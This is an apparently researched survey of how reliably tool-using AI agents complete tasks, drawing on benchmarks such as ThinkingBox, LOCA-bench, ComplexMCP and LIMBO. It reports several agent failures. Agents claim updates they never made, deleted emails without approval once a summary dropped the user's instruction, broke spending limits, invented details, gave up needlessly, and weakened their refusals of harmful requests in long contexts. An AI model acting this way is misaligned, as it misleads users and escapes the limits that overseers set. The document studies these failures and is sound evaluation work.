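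Bandi and colleagues conclude that as models improve, their failures shift from choosing tools to the later stages of a task. Each category's share of total failures does shift this way, but the stronger model fails less often in every category. Task understanding makes up a larger share of its failures only because its tool-use failures have fallen even faster.

The most common specific failure was calling no tool (36.0 per cent on average), followed by stopping after part of the task (25.8 per cent). Wrong arguments accounted for 14.2 per cent. The team infers that models have less trouble operating tools than recognising that they need one and persisting until the task is done. These figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, and the failures that remain at 88 per cent may differ.

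### Checking the records

Every task in MCP-Atlas only reads data, so the final answer is the result of the work. When an agent changes records, its answer may not match what it did. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A grader that reads only the conversation might pass this run.

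Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used ThinkingBox to test models on 507 tasks of this kind. The tasks come from online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A run proceeds as follows:

1. ThinkingBox starts new MCP server processes for this run alone and loads the task's records into them.
2. The agent talks to a simulated user, played by another model, and calls tools. The user gives details such as the booking number only when the agent asks.
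3. When the conversation ends, ThinkingBox collects the records through a tool that the agent can't see.
4. It compares them with the expected records. A missing, wrong or additional change fails the run.
5. It shuts the processes down, so the next run starts from the same records.

Li and colleagues call each set of processes an isolated MCP session. These ThinkingBox sessions are unrelated to the sessions that the July revision removed from the protocol. Without this isolation, a booking changed in one run would spoil the next.

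For 30 of the tasks, the judge also checks the final message. In the hotel example, the agent has to mention that the quiet room depends on availability. For the other 477 tasks, the judge checks only the records, so an agent that does the work correctly but describes it wrongly still passes.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found that they often looked successful. In 81 per cent, the agent had called at least one tool that changes data and ended the conversation normally. In 67 per cent, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Yet 43 per cent of the failed runs left a change in the records that nobody had asked for, and 25 per cent lacked a required change.

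On average, in 80 per cent of a model's failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for write access. Company policy was to treat this as a new access request. The agent instead tried to grant the higher level directly, received an error message that the employee already had access, and never resolved the problem.

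For the strongest models, the share of such failures was even higher, at 96 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 97 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In MCP-Atlas, the share of tool-use failures had fallen as models improved. The figures don't really conflict, because the categories differ. Li and colleagues looked for unrepaired tool errors first, so they counted a run with both an unrepaired tool error and a wrong update at the end only as a tool failure.

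### Twenty runs of the same task

Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability *p* each time, independently of other attempts. Two quantities describe what happens over *k* attempts:

- The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers call this pass@k.
- The chance that every attempt succeeds is *pᵏ*, which they write as pass^k.

As the number of attempts *k* grows, the chance of at least one success rises while the chance that every attempt succeeds falls. If each attempt has a success probability of *p* = 0.9, at least one success in twenty is practically certain, but all twenty succeed only 12 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of twenty successes in a row, *p* has to be about 0.995.

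Microsoft's first results, in August 2026, covered 12 models. Li and colleagues later extended the comparison to 18, and each model made 10,140 runs. These are the seven with the highest single-run scores:

| Model | Average over single runs | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved 20 times out of 20 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 per cent | 79.1 per cent | 241 tasks (47.5 per cent) | 106 tasks |
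| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 per cent | 91.1 per cent | 128 tasks (25.2 per cent) | 45 tasks |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9 per cent | 86.8 per cent | 82 tasks (16.2 per cent) | 67 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 per cent | 88.6 per cent | 102 tasks (20.1 per cent) | 58 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 per cent | 71.0 per cent | 231 tasks (45.6 per cent) | 147 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 per cent | 93.9 per cent | 68 tasks (13.4 per cent) | 31 tasks |
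| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 per cent | 89.4 per cent | 38 tasks (7.5 per cent) | 54 tasks |

The other eleven models ranged from GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 46.3 per cent of single runs and solved 44 tasks every time, down to MiniMax-M2.5, which succeeded on 0.2 per cent and had no task that it solved every time.

The table gives task counts because the paper's own percentages for success in all twenty runs are mostly estimates, based on a formula that gives partial credit for near misses. A task solved in 19 of the 20 runs adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 of a task. GPT-5.4's estimate is 30.6 per cent, but the model solved only 25.2 per cent of the tasks in all twenty runs.

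Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same single-run score, but Opus 5 is much more consistent. It always solved 241 tasks, never solved 106 and had mixed results on 160. A company could test Opus 5 on its own tasks, assign it the kinds it always solves and leave the rest to people. This would work less well with GPT-5.4, which had mixed results on 334 tasks, about two-thirds of the total. GPT-5.4 is the better choice when somebody can check each result and retry without doing harm, as with a draft or code that has tests. Retrying is much less useful for a refund, since a failed attempt may already have paid the wrong customer.

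Even twenty successes out of twenty are only modest evidence of reliability. A model that fails a task 5 per cent of the time would still succeed in all twenty trials about a third of the time. That failure rate would matter a great deal to a company that handles thousands of refunds a week.

The benchmark has weaknesses that could lower the scores. Li and colleagues counted technical faults, such as a failed connection to a model, as failed runs. Most models ran at medium reasoning effort, while several of the top MCP-Atlas scores come from higher settings. The simulated user sometimes invented details. Two judge models flagged 6.3 per cent of its follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The user's wording also varied from run to run, so some of the inconsistency may have come from that variation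 rather than from the agent. Real customers also vary in their wording, and they are less cooperative than the simulated user.

Other benchmarks show a similar gap. Microsoft (2026) ran GPT-5.1 five times on each task in another of its tests, STATE-Bench, and the model completed only about 30 per cent of the travel tasks all five times. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. The best model solved 51 per cent. The strongest models scored seven or eight percentage points higher when judged on a single attempt.

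### Do errors compound?

ThinkingBox tasks are fairly short. Opus 5 made about ten tool calls per run, and the context stayed too small for the results to show much about how agents perform as it fills up. On longer tasks, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of success at each step would complete 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, but only if errors are independent and the agent never repairs one.

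If the agent catches and corrects nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The decline is still exponential, and the chance is back to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps, so the agent can work ten times as long at the same reliability.

ThinkingBox gives a rough idea of how often agents repair tool errors. Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run. If those errors were spread at random and each one made its run fail, fewer than one run in five would succeed, but two-thirds did. The errors may have clustered in the failed runs, so this doesn't give an exact repair rate. Agents can repair only the errors they notice, and the later an error occurs in a run, the less time they have to find it.

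Errors aren't independent either. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and gets one step in ten wrong on the other. Its average success rate per step is still 99 per cent, but it completes 90 per cent of its 100-step tasks, instead of the 37 per cent expected if errors were independent. The ThinkingBox results partly fit this pattern. If Opus 5 had a 66.5 per cent chance of success on every task, it would almost never solve any task twenty times in a row, but it did so on 241 tasks. Much of its unreliability is concentrated in particular tasks, perhaps because it misreads the same policy every time.

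Success does fall as tasks get longer, though. In DynamicMCPBench it averaged 39 per cent for tasks that need one or two tools in sequence, 23 per cent for three or four, and 13 per cent for five or more. Each increase in length removed a little over 40 per cent of the successes, which is roughly what compounding errors would produce. But the longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as involving more servers. The scoring adds to the effect. DynamicMCPBench replays recorded tool results and returns an error for any call without a match in the recording, so a longer task gives an agent more chances to take a valid route that wasn't recorded.

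### A proof about distortion

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that errors accumulate steadily and predictably instead of growing exponentially. After each tool call, they compare the model's response with the facts it should contain and give it a distortion score between 0 and 1. The score combines wrong or missing facts with a measure of how far the response differs in meaning from those it should contain. The total distortion after *T* calls, *D(T)*, is the sum of these scores.

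Their proof follows the best available prediction of the final total as the run proceeds. Such a series of predictions is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. If no single call can shift the prediction by more than a fixed amount, a standard result called Azuma's inequality limits how far the actual total can exceed its expected value, E[*D(T)*]. With a probability of at least 1 − *η*,

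*D(T)* − E[*D(T)*] < √(2*T*(1 + *C*)² ln(1/*η*)), where *C* = *α*/(1 − *βB*).

The excess therefore grows with the square root of the number of calls. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The influence of a response on later ones fades by a constant factor *β* at each step.
- Each response directly affects at most *B* later queries, and *βB* is less than 1.
- Small changes in what the model reads cause only small changes in what it writes. The constant *α*, which is at most 1, describes this stability.
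- The tools are deterministic, so the same call always returns the same result.

Fan and colleagues tested the prediction on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using stored tool results. After ten calls, the total averaged 5.26 for Qwen2 and 4.92 for Llama 3, or about half a point per call. It grew at a similar pace in chains of up to 60 calls, although the team ran only six such chains per setting.

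The linear growth is less reassuring than it sounds, because each call adds at most 1 to the total, so the total can't grow faster than linearly however badly the agent performs. The proof's main contribution is the limit on how much runs differ, but that limit is loose. With *β* = 0.7, *B* = 1, *α* = 1 and *η* = 0.05, it exceeds *T*, the highest possible total, for any chain shorter than about 113 calls. For their tests, Fan and colleagues calculated a narrower limit from measured data, but for Qwen2 after ten calls it was still 9.15, when the highest possible total was 10.

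Distortion can also grow linearly while the chance of success falls exponentially. If an agent makes independent errors in 1 per cent of its steps, the average number of errors grows linearly, from one in 100 steps to two in 200. But its chance of making no errors falls from 37 per cent over 100 steps to 13 per cent over 200. The compounding argument is about this chance, which matters more than the amount of error covered by the proof if a single mistake, such as a wrong payment, ruins the task.

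The assumption that an error's influence fades suits a chain of factual questions better than work that changes records. A deleted file stays deleted, and an agent that has picked up the wrong basket identifier may keep using it until the task ends. Fan and colleagues recommend returning to an authoritative source about every nine steps, because at *β* = 0.7 an error's influence has fallen below 5 per cent by then. Regular checks are sensible for other agents too, but the nine-step interval applies only where errors fade at that rate.

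### Tasks that take people hours

Newer benchmarks use much longer tasks. Mercor's APEX-Agents gives agents tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours and involve Google's office tools. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in September 2026 with 75.5 per cent, followed by Opus 5.5 with 73.5 and Fable 5.1 with 68.6. The margins of error are nearly five points either way, so the first two are effectively tied. These scores are evidence against the idea that agents inevitably fail on long work. But a single percentage can't show whether a model solves the same three-quarters of the tasks every time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differed in that kind of consistency in ThinkingBox.

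METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead estimates a time horizon for each model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines this as the time people need for software tasks that the model solves with 50 per cent probability. A twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for twelve hours or can reliably do every twelve-hour job. At 50 per cent per attempt, the chance of twenty successes in a row is about one in a million.

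The horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, up from about five for Opus 4.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the model. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks about a working week long, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

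The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the estimates under different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian found that equal multiples of human time don't represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

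Tasks with a checkable result may also overstate what models can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

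## Tool output that fills the context: LOCA-bench

ThinkingBox's tasks left most of the context empty. Longer tasks fill it, partly because the harness loads tool definitions before the work starts and every tool call adds a result. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents the same tasks with more and more data to read, and the best score fell from 96 to 21 per cent.

### What a hundred calls add up to

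Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives token counts for the tool definitions of an agent with five MCP servers. GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens, Slack's 11 take 21,000, and the 12 from Sentry, Grafana and Splunk take 8,000, for a total of 55,000. Many models can take in at most 200,000 tokens at once (their context window), so the definitions fill more than a quarter of that space before the user asks for anything.

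The model rereads the whole context at every step. If the tool definitions take *D* tokens and each call with its result takes *r* tokens, then over *n* calls the model runs *n* + 1 times and reads (*n* + 1)*D* + *rn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. The table uses *D* = 55,000 and a modest *r* = 1,000.

| Calls | Context at the end | Definitions read | Calls and results read | Total read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
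| 10 | 65,000 | 0.61 million | 0.06 million | 0.66 million |
| 100 | 155,000 | 5.6 million | 5.1 million | 10.6 million |
| 200 | 255,000 | 11.1 million | 20.1 million | 31.2 million |

Tool definitions make up most of the total input a model processes in a short run, but accumulated tool results overtake them in a long run because the total input from results grows with the square of the number of calls.

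Model providers usually charge less for text that the model has just processed. With a 90 per cent discount on all repeated text, the run of a hundred calls would cost the same as 1.2 million tokens at full price. But the discount doesn't shorten the context, and the model still has to find the relevant parts at every step.

### The same task in a larger environment

In one LOCA-bench task, the agent has to collect final-exam details from a course website and from emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. A generator builds the courses, announcements and emails from templates, so Zeng and colleagues can vary the number of courses, or add irrelevant messages and courses without exams, without changing the agent's instructions.

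To measure the size of an environment, a script makes the tool calls that an agent would need and counts the tokens in the combined output. There are 15 tasks, each in seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random variants of each size. The servers are local imitations of services such as Google Calendar, and a script checks the records at the end. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of the seven sizes:

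| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
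| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Part of the decline comes from overflow. At the 128K size, Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, and the harness dropped the oldest text to make room. Overflow can't explain Gemini 3 Flash's results, though. Its runs at that size averaged about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its window, and it still solved only a third as many tasks as at 8K.

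A larger environment also means more work. A schedule for a hundred courses has more entries to get wrong than a schedule for ten, even if the instructions are identical. LOCA-bench doesn't separate this effect from the difficulty of reading a long context.

Newer models do much better. In *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-Max solved 86.7 per cent of the tasks at 128K and 65.3 per cent at 256K, using a harness that summarises old history. But *Beyond Memory* (October 2026) tested three models on LOCA-bench and found that success still generally fell as the environment grew.

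### The first hundred products

Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to find every product in an online shop that met certain criteria and save the list to a file:

1. The agent asked the shop's server for its products and received the first page, with 100 of them.
2. It checked these and found that none met the criteria.
3. It concluded that the shop had no such product and stopped, leaving the file empty.

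The shop had more than 200 products, and some on the later pages qualified. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the length of the first page led the model to mistake it for the whole catalogue. The tool worked correctly and returned no error, so checking for failed calls would not have caught the mistake.

Models often stopped early. As environments grew beyond 96,000 tokens, most stopped making more calls, although there was more to read. Models also corrupted data they had already retrieved. In one run, the agent correctly found a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine but later recorded it as 2.46.

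### Three hundred tools and a cart that isn't empty

In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the other source of context growth, tool definitions, by giving agents more than 300 of them at once. These took up about 30,000 tokens, over 90 per cent of the text in an average run with the best model. The 47 tasks use simulated applications for things such as shopping, messaging and flights, and the applications' tools depend on one another. For example, an agent may have to look up the recipient's identifier and unblock the contact before it can send a message.

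Gemini 3 Flash solved the most tasks, 55.3 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44.7 and GLM-4.7 with 42.6. GPT-5.1 solved 19.1 per cent. Three volunteers who used the same tools from a command line averaged 93.6 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models have improved greatly on other tool benchmarks such as MCP-Atlas.

When Li and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant tools, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got clearly worse as the list of tools approached its full length. The stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, were affected much less, but they still failed about half the tasks for other reasons.

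The most widespread failure was assuming a clean starting state. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana from an earlier session. The agent added the requested items and checked out without looking at what was already in the cart, so it bought the banana too. Leftover items may become more common now that MCP servers can keep a cart between conversations.

Agents also gave up after temporary faults, which ComplexMCP produces on purpose. They said the task was impossible and politely explained why, instead of retrying or taking another route. GPT-5.1 was especially prone to this and averaged only 2.6 successful calls per task, whereas the volunteers needed about ten.

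### Refusals in long contexts

A long context can also change whether an agent refuses a harmful request. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) padded harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for the misuse of agents, with up to 200,000 tokens. With random tokens after the request, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to 10 per cent according to the abstract, but only by half according to the detailed results. GPT-5 refused often at every length tested.

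GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks also halved, so the extra refusals are not a sign of greater safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them.

These are older models, and newer tests use different set-ups. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers 15 frontier models. They generally refused openly harmful requests but were less likely to refuse when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments, particularly in longer contexts. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (October 2026) examines agents that handle images as well as text. They refused less often as tool results accumulated, and repeating the original request and image reduced failures to refuse by an average of 7.6 per cent. The newer evidence points more consistently towards weaker refusals than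 the 2025 results did.

### Searching for tools on demand

A harness can leave most tool definitions out of the context and give the model a search tool instead. To use GitHub, the model searches for a relevant tool, and the harness loads the three to five definitions that match. In Anthropic's example, the context used before any work began fell from 77,000 to 8,700 tokens. If definitions took 3,500 tokens instead of 55,000, the model would read about 5.4 million tokens over the run of a hundred calls, roughly half as many as before.

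Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for Opus 4.5. But each search adds a step, and the model can find only the tools it searches for.

In ComplexMCP, tool search made results worse. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate dropped from 55.3 to 36.9 per cent when it had to search for tools during the task, and to 13.5 per cent when the harness chose 30 tools at the start by their similarity to the request. Sending a message may require unblocking a contact first, but a search by meaning can miss the unblocking tool because its description doesn't resemble the request. The search also relied on a small, older language model, and a better one might reduce the drop. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded permanently, and developers could do the same for tools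 that other tools depend on.

### Calling tools from code

Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which team members exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the agent fetches the expenses of 20 people one by one, and more than 2,000 items enter its context. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that fetches the expenses, adds them up and compares the totals with the budgets. The program runs in a sandbox, and only the names and totals of the two or three people over budget reach the model. On complex research tasks, programmatic tool calling reduced average token use by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297.

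Zeng and colleagues compared several remedies at the 128K size. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Remedy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Summarising the history | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Files for the model's own notes | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

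Each score is based on 75 runs, so a three-point difference is about two runs. Code was the only remedy that clearly improved all three models' scores, and it also shortened their runs by a quarter or more. A program can fetch pages until none are left, which would have prevented the mistake with the first hundred products.

Lin and colleagues found a larger advantage for calling tools from code with Qwen3.8-Max. At 256K, the agent that did this solved 85.3 per cent of the tasks, 20 points more than the summarising agent. This suggests that much of LOCA-bench's decline is avoidable. It doesn't show whether long contexts or the additional work caused the decline, because code helps with both.

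The method requires a secure place to run model-written code and a model that writes such code well. Lin and colleagues also tested a more elaborate system, Scroll, which keeps the agent's whole history available to the programs it writes. With Scroll at 256K, Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.7 per cent, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 22.7 per cent. Filtering also hides mistakes. If the program searches for the wrong date format and finds no expenses, the model receives only an empty result.

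### A separate context for each subtask

An agent can also use subagents, which work in their own contexts and return only short answers. Suppose ten subagents make ten calls each, and each subagent returns 1,000 tokens to the main agent. Under the earlier assumptions, all the agents together read 7.3 million tokens instead of 10.6 million, and no context exceeds 65,000 tokens. Most of the 7.3 million are tool definitions, because every subagent loads all 55,000 tokens of them. Giving each subagent only the tools it needs would save far more, but the main agent would have to choose the right tools.

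In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0 per cent at 128K in the basic harness and 26.7 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which offers subagents. On the course-website tasks, Opus 4.5 started many subagents to collect quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools they needed. They returned nothing useful, so the main agent had to start again with a fuller context, and it eventually invented some of the details. The Claude Agent harness differs in other ways too, so subagents may not account for the whole drop in score. Work passed between agents can also fail for reasons of trust, which a later section covers.

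### What a summary loses

Most harnesses for long tasks rely on compaction, which replaces older history with a summary. This lets a run go on indefinitely, but writing the summaries takes time and money. *Folio* (Ruan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured a harness that summarised once its context reached about 900,000 tokens. The median summary took 101 seconds, and summaries made up about 12 per cent of the total cost.

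Folio, an alternative to summarising, replaces old results with one-line entries and keeps the full text in files, which the agent can retrieve using the handle in each entry. This takes 0.6 seconds and no model call. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Folio solved 66 of 75 LOCA-bench tasks, compared with 54 for the summarising harness, at less than half the cost. Much of the saving came from shortening the context earlier, at a median of 242,000 tokens. Claude Code solved 59 tasks, and the difference between its score and Folio's could be due to chance.

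Summaries often do little harm to benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness summarised early or late. An agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out by rereading its own files, but not a rule that the user stated only in the conversation. One benchmark's instructions contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

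In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when prompted only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

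Two other experiments indicate that agents break rules because the summary omits them, not because the context is shorter. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents crossed their limits in none of the runs when the summary kept the rules, and in 87 per cent when it omitted them. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models with summaries that had to be very short. Violations rose from 0 to 30 per cent on average after compaction, though GLM-5.1 had none. Violations rose far more for company rules, such as a spending limit, than for norms the models had learned in training, such as protecting personal data. A user's or company's own restrictions are therefore the most likely to be lost.

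The remedy takes few tokens if the harness can identify which sentences are rules. Chen copied the rules unchanged into the context after every summary, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules in the system message, which many harnesses never summarise, also survived. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to extract the user's constraints, which preserved over 90 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent in ordinary summaries.

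When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session without the reminder, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) warns that a summary can alter what seems settled in this way, and that the agent has little reason to check because it doesn't know what is missing. A harness that blocks the deletion tool until the user approves would not depend on the summary.

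## Duplicate actions after a timeout: the LIMBO experiment

When the reply to a tool call doesn't arrive, an agent may carry out the same action twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, recorded a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on a simulated LinkedIn:

1. The agent published the announcement, and the call timed out.
2. It listed the latest LinkedIn posts and didn't find the announcement.
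3. It published the announcement again, this time successfully.
4. It listed the posts once more, opened a ticket, emailed the release team and reported the task as completed.
5. The first request took effect 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, so LinkedIn now had two announcements.

The agent checked before repeating the call, as a careful engineer would, but the first request was still in progress at that point.

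### Why a timeout is ambiguous

A timeout means only that the client has stopped waiting. Three different things may have happened:

- The service never executed the request, so the agent has to send it again.
- The service executed the request but the reply got lost, so sending it again creates a duplicate.
- The request is still in progress. A check finds nothing yet, and sending it again creates a duplicate as soon as the first request completes.

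The client receives the same error in all three cases, and MCP doesn't remove the ambiguity. Under MCP's cancellation rules, a client should set a time limit for every request and cancel any that exceed it. Over HTTP, it cancels by closing the connection that would have carried the reply. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat the closed connection as a cancellation but only recommends that it stop the work. A server that has already finished, or can't stop, may ignore the cancellation. A payment can therefore go through after the client has cancelled the request, and the client gets no reply confirming the payment.

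The Model Context Protocol requires the client to use a new request number if it sends the call again, so the server can't use that number to recognise the second request as a repeat.

An idempotency key is a label that the client sends with a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. In another run, Opus 5.5 made up the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`. If the service has already received a request with the same key, it returns the original result instead of acting again. Some operations are idempotent without a key. For example, setting a ticket's status to "resolved" twice has the same effect as setting it once.

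### Six services and twelve faults

Li built LIMBO, published in September 2026, to find out whether a better model, harness or tool contract prevents duplicates. The tool contract specifies how a service's tools behave, such as whether a tool accepts an idempotency key and how soon a new record appears in a search. LIMBO simulates six services that agents can reach through MCP: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Only the billing service and one social platform accept keys. The sent-email folder can be two minutes out of date, and one platform has no list of posts.

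The tasks come from twelve templates, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance department. The longest takes about ten writes (calls that change something) across five services. In each faulty run, LIMBO attaches one fault to one write. There are twelve kinds:

| What the agent receives | What has happened | Safe reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing | Check, then send again |
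| Timeout | The action took effect, but the reply got lost | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout | The request will take effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Send again with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | The request will take effect after 40 seconds to two hours | Send again with the same key |
| Timeout on a batch | The first half took effect | Check, then send only the missing rows |
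| Server error (HTTP 500) | Nothing | Check, then send again |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | The action took effect | Check, then leave it |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and it took effect twice | Send a key in advance |
| Four unambiguous errors, such as a rate limit or a renamed field | Nothing | Wait, stop or correct the call |

The agent can also wait in simulated time or ask an on-call operator, who looks up what actually happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent files a report with a status and a list of any operations whose outcome it considers uncertain.

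LIMBO keeps a ledger of every effect that a service carries out, and a program grades each run against it. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the ledger still shows the duplicate charge, which comparing final account balances could miss.

Li tested nine models in a minimal harness, and some of them also in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The experiments totaled 25,930 runs.

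### Where checking works and where it fails

The six strongest models created a duplicate in only 0.5 per cent of runs where the action had taken effect but the acknowledgement was lost. They almost always checked before sending the call again. They created duplicates in 56 per cent of runs when the request was still in progress, and in 74 per cent when the network delivered a request twice. The table gives each model's duplicate rates. Its first column combines lost acknowledgements with misleading server errors and half-finished batches.

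| Model | Faults that a check can resolve | Request still in progress | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 per cent | 25 per cent | 74 per cent |
| GPT-6-sol | 0 per cent | 46 per cent | 74 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1 per cent | 65 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | 68 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 per cent | 59 per cent | 74 per cent |
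| Grok 4.7 | 11 per cent | 72 per cent | 75 per cent |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 per cent | 70 per cent | 75 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 per cent | 71 per cent | 75 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 (incomplete data) | 83 per cent | 84 per cent | 85 per cent |

When the request had never taken effect, the agents completed the task 99 per cent of the time and created almost no duplicates. The problem was that they couldn't distinguish that case from the others, not simply that they were too eager to retry. Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out action had taken effect. The agent's first step after the timeout was the same in 87 per cent of pairs, about as often as when the two runs had identical situations.

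Waiting before the check could help in principle, but the agents did not wait long enough. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before sending the call again ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services whose lists were out of date. On Weibo, for example, a new post can take three minutes to appear. If the request takes 90 seconds to complete, the post may not appear until four and a half minutes after the agent sent the request. The agents counted the three minutes from the timeout, so they checked too early.

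When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key in the original request can prevent one. Eight of the nine models therefore had nearly the same rate in this case, because the outcome depended on whether the service accepted a key or the operation was already idempotent.

The models do differ when a request is still in progress. GPT-6 Astra created far fewer duplicates than Grok 4.7, partly because it sometimes asked the operator. In one run with the same LinkedIn fault as above, it asked instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared only once. The strongest models also did better on services where they couldn't check whether a write had succeeded, duplicating 13 per cent of writes there compared with 28 per cent where they could read an up-to-date list. They nearly always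 asked the operator when they had no list, but relied on the list when there was one, even though it couldn't show a request still in progress.

### Model, harness and tool contract

Li then estimated how much of the variation in duplicates each factor accounts for. The method adds the factors to a statistical model in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

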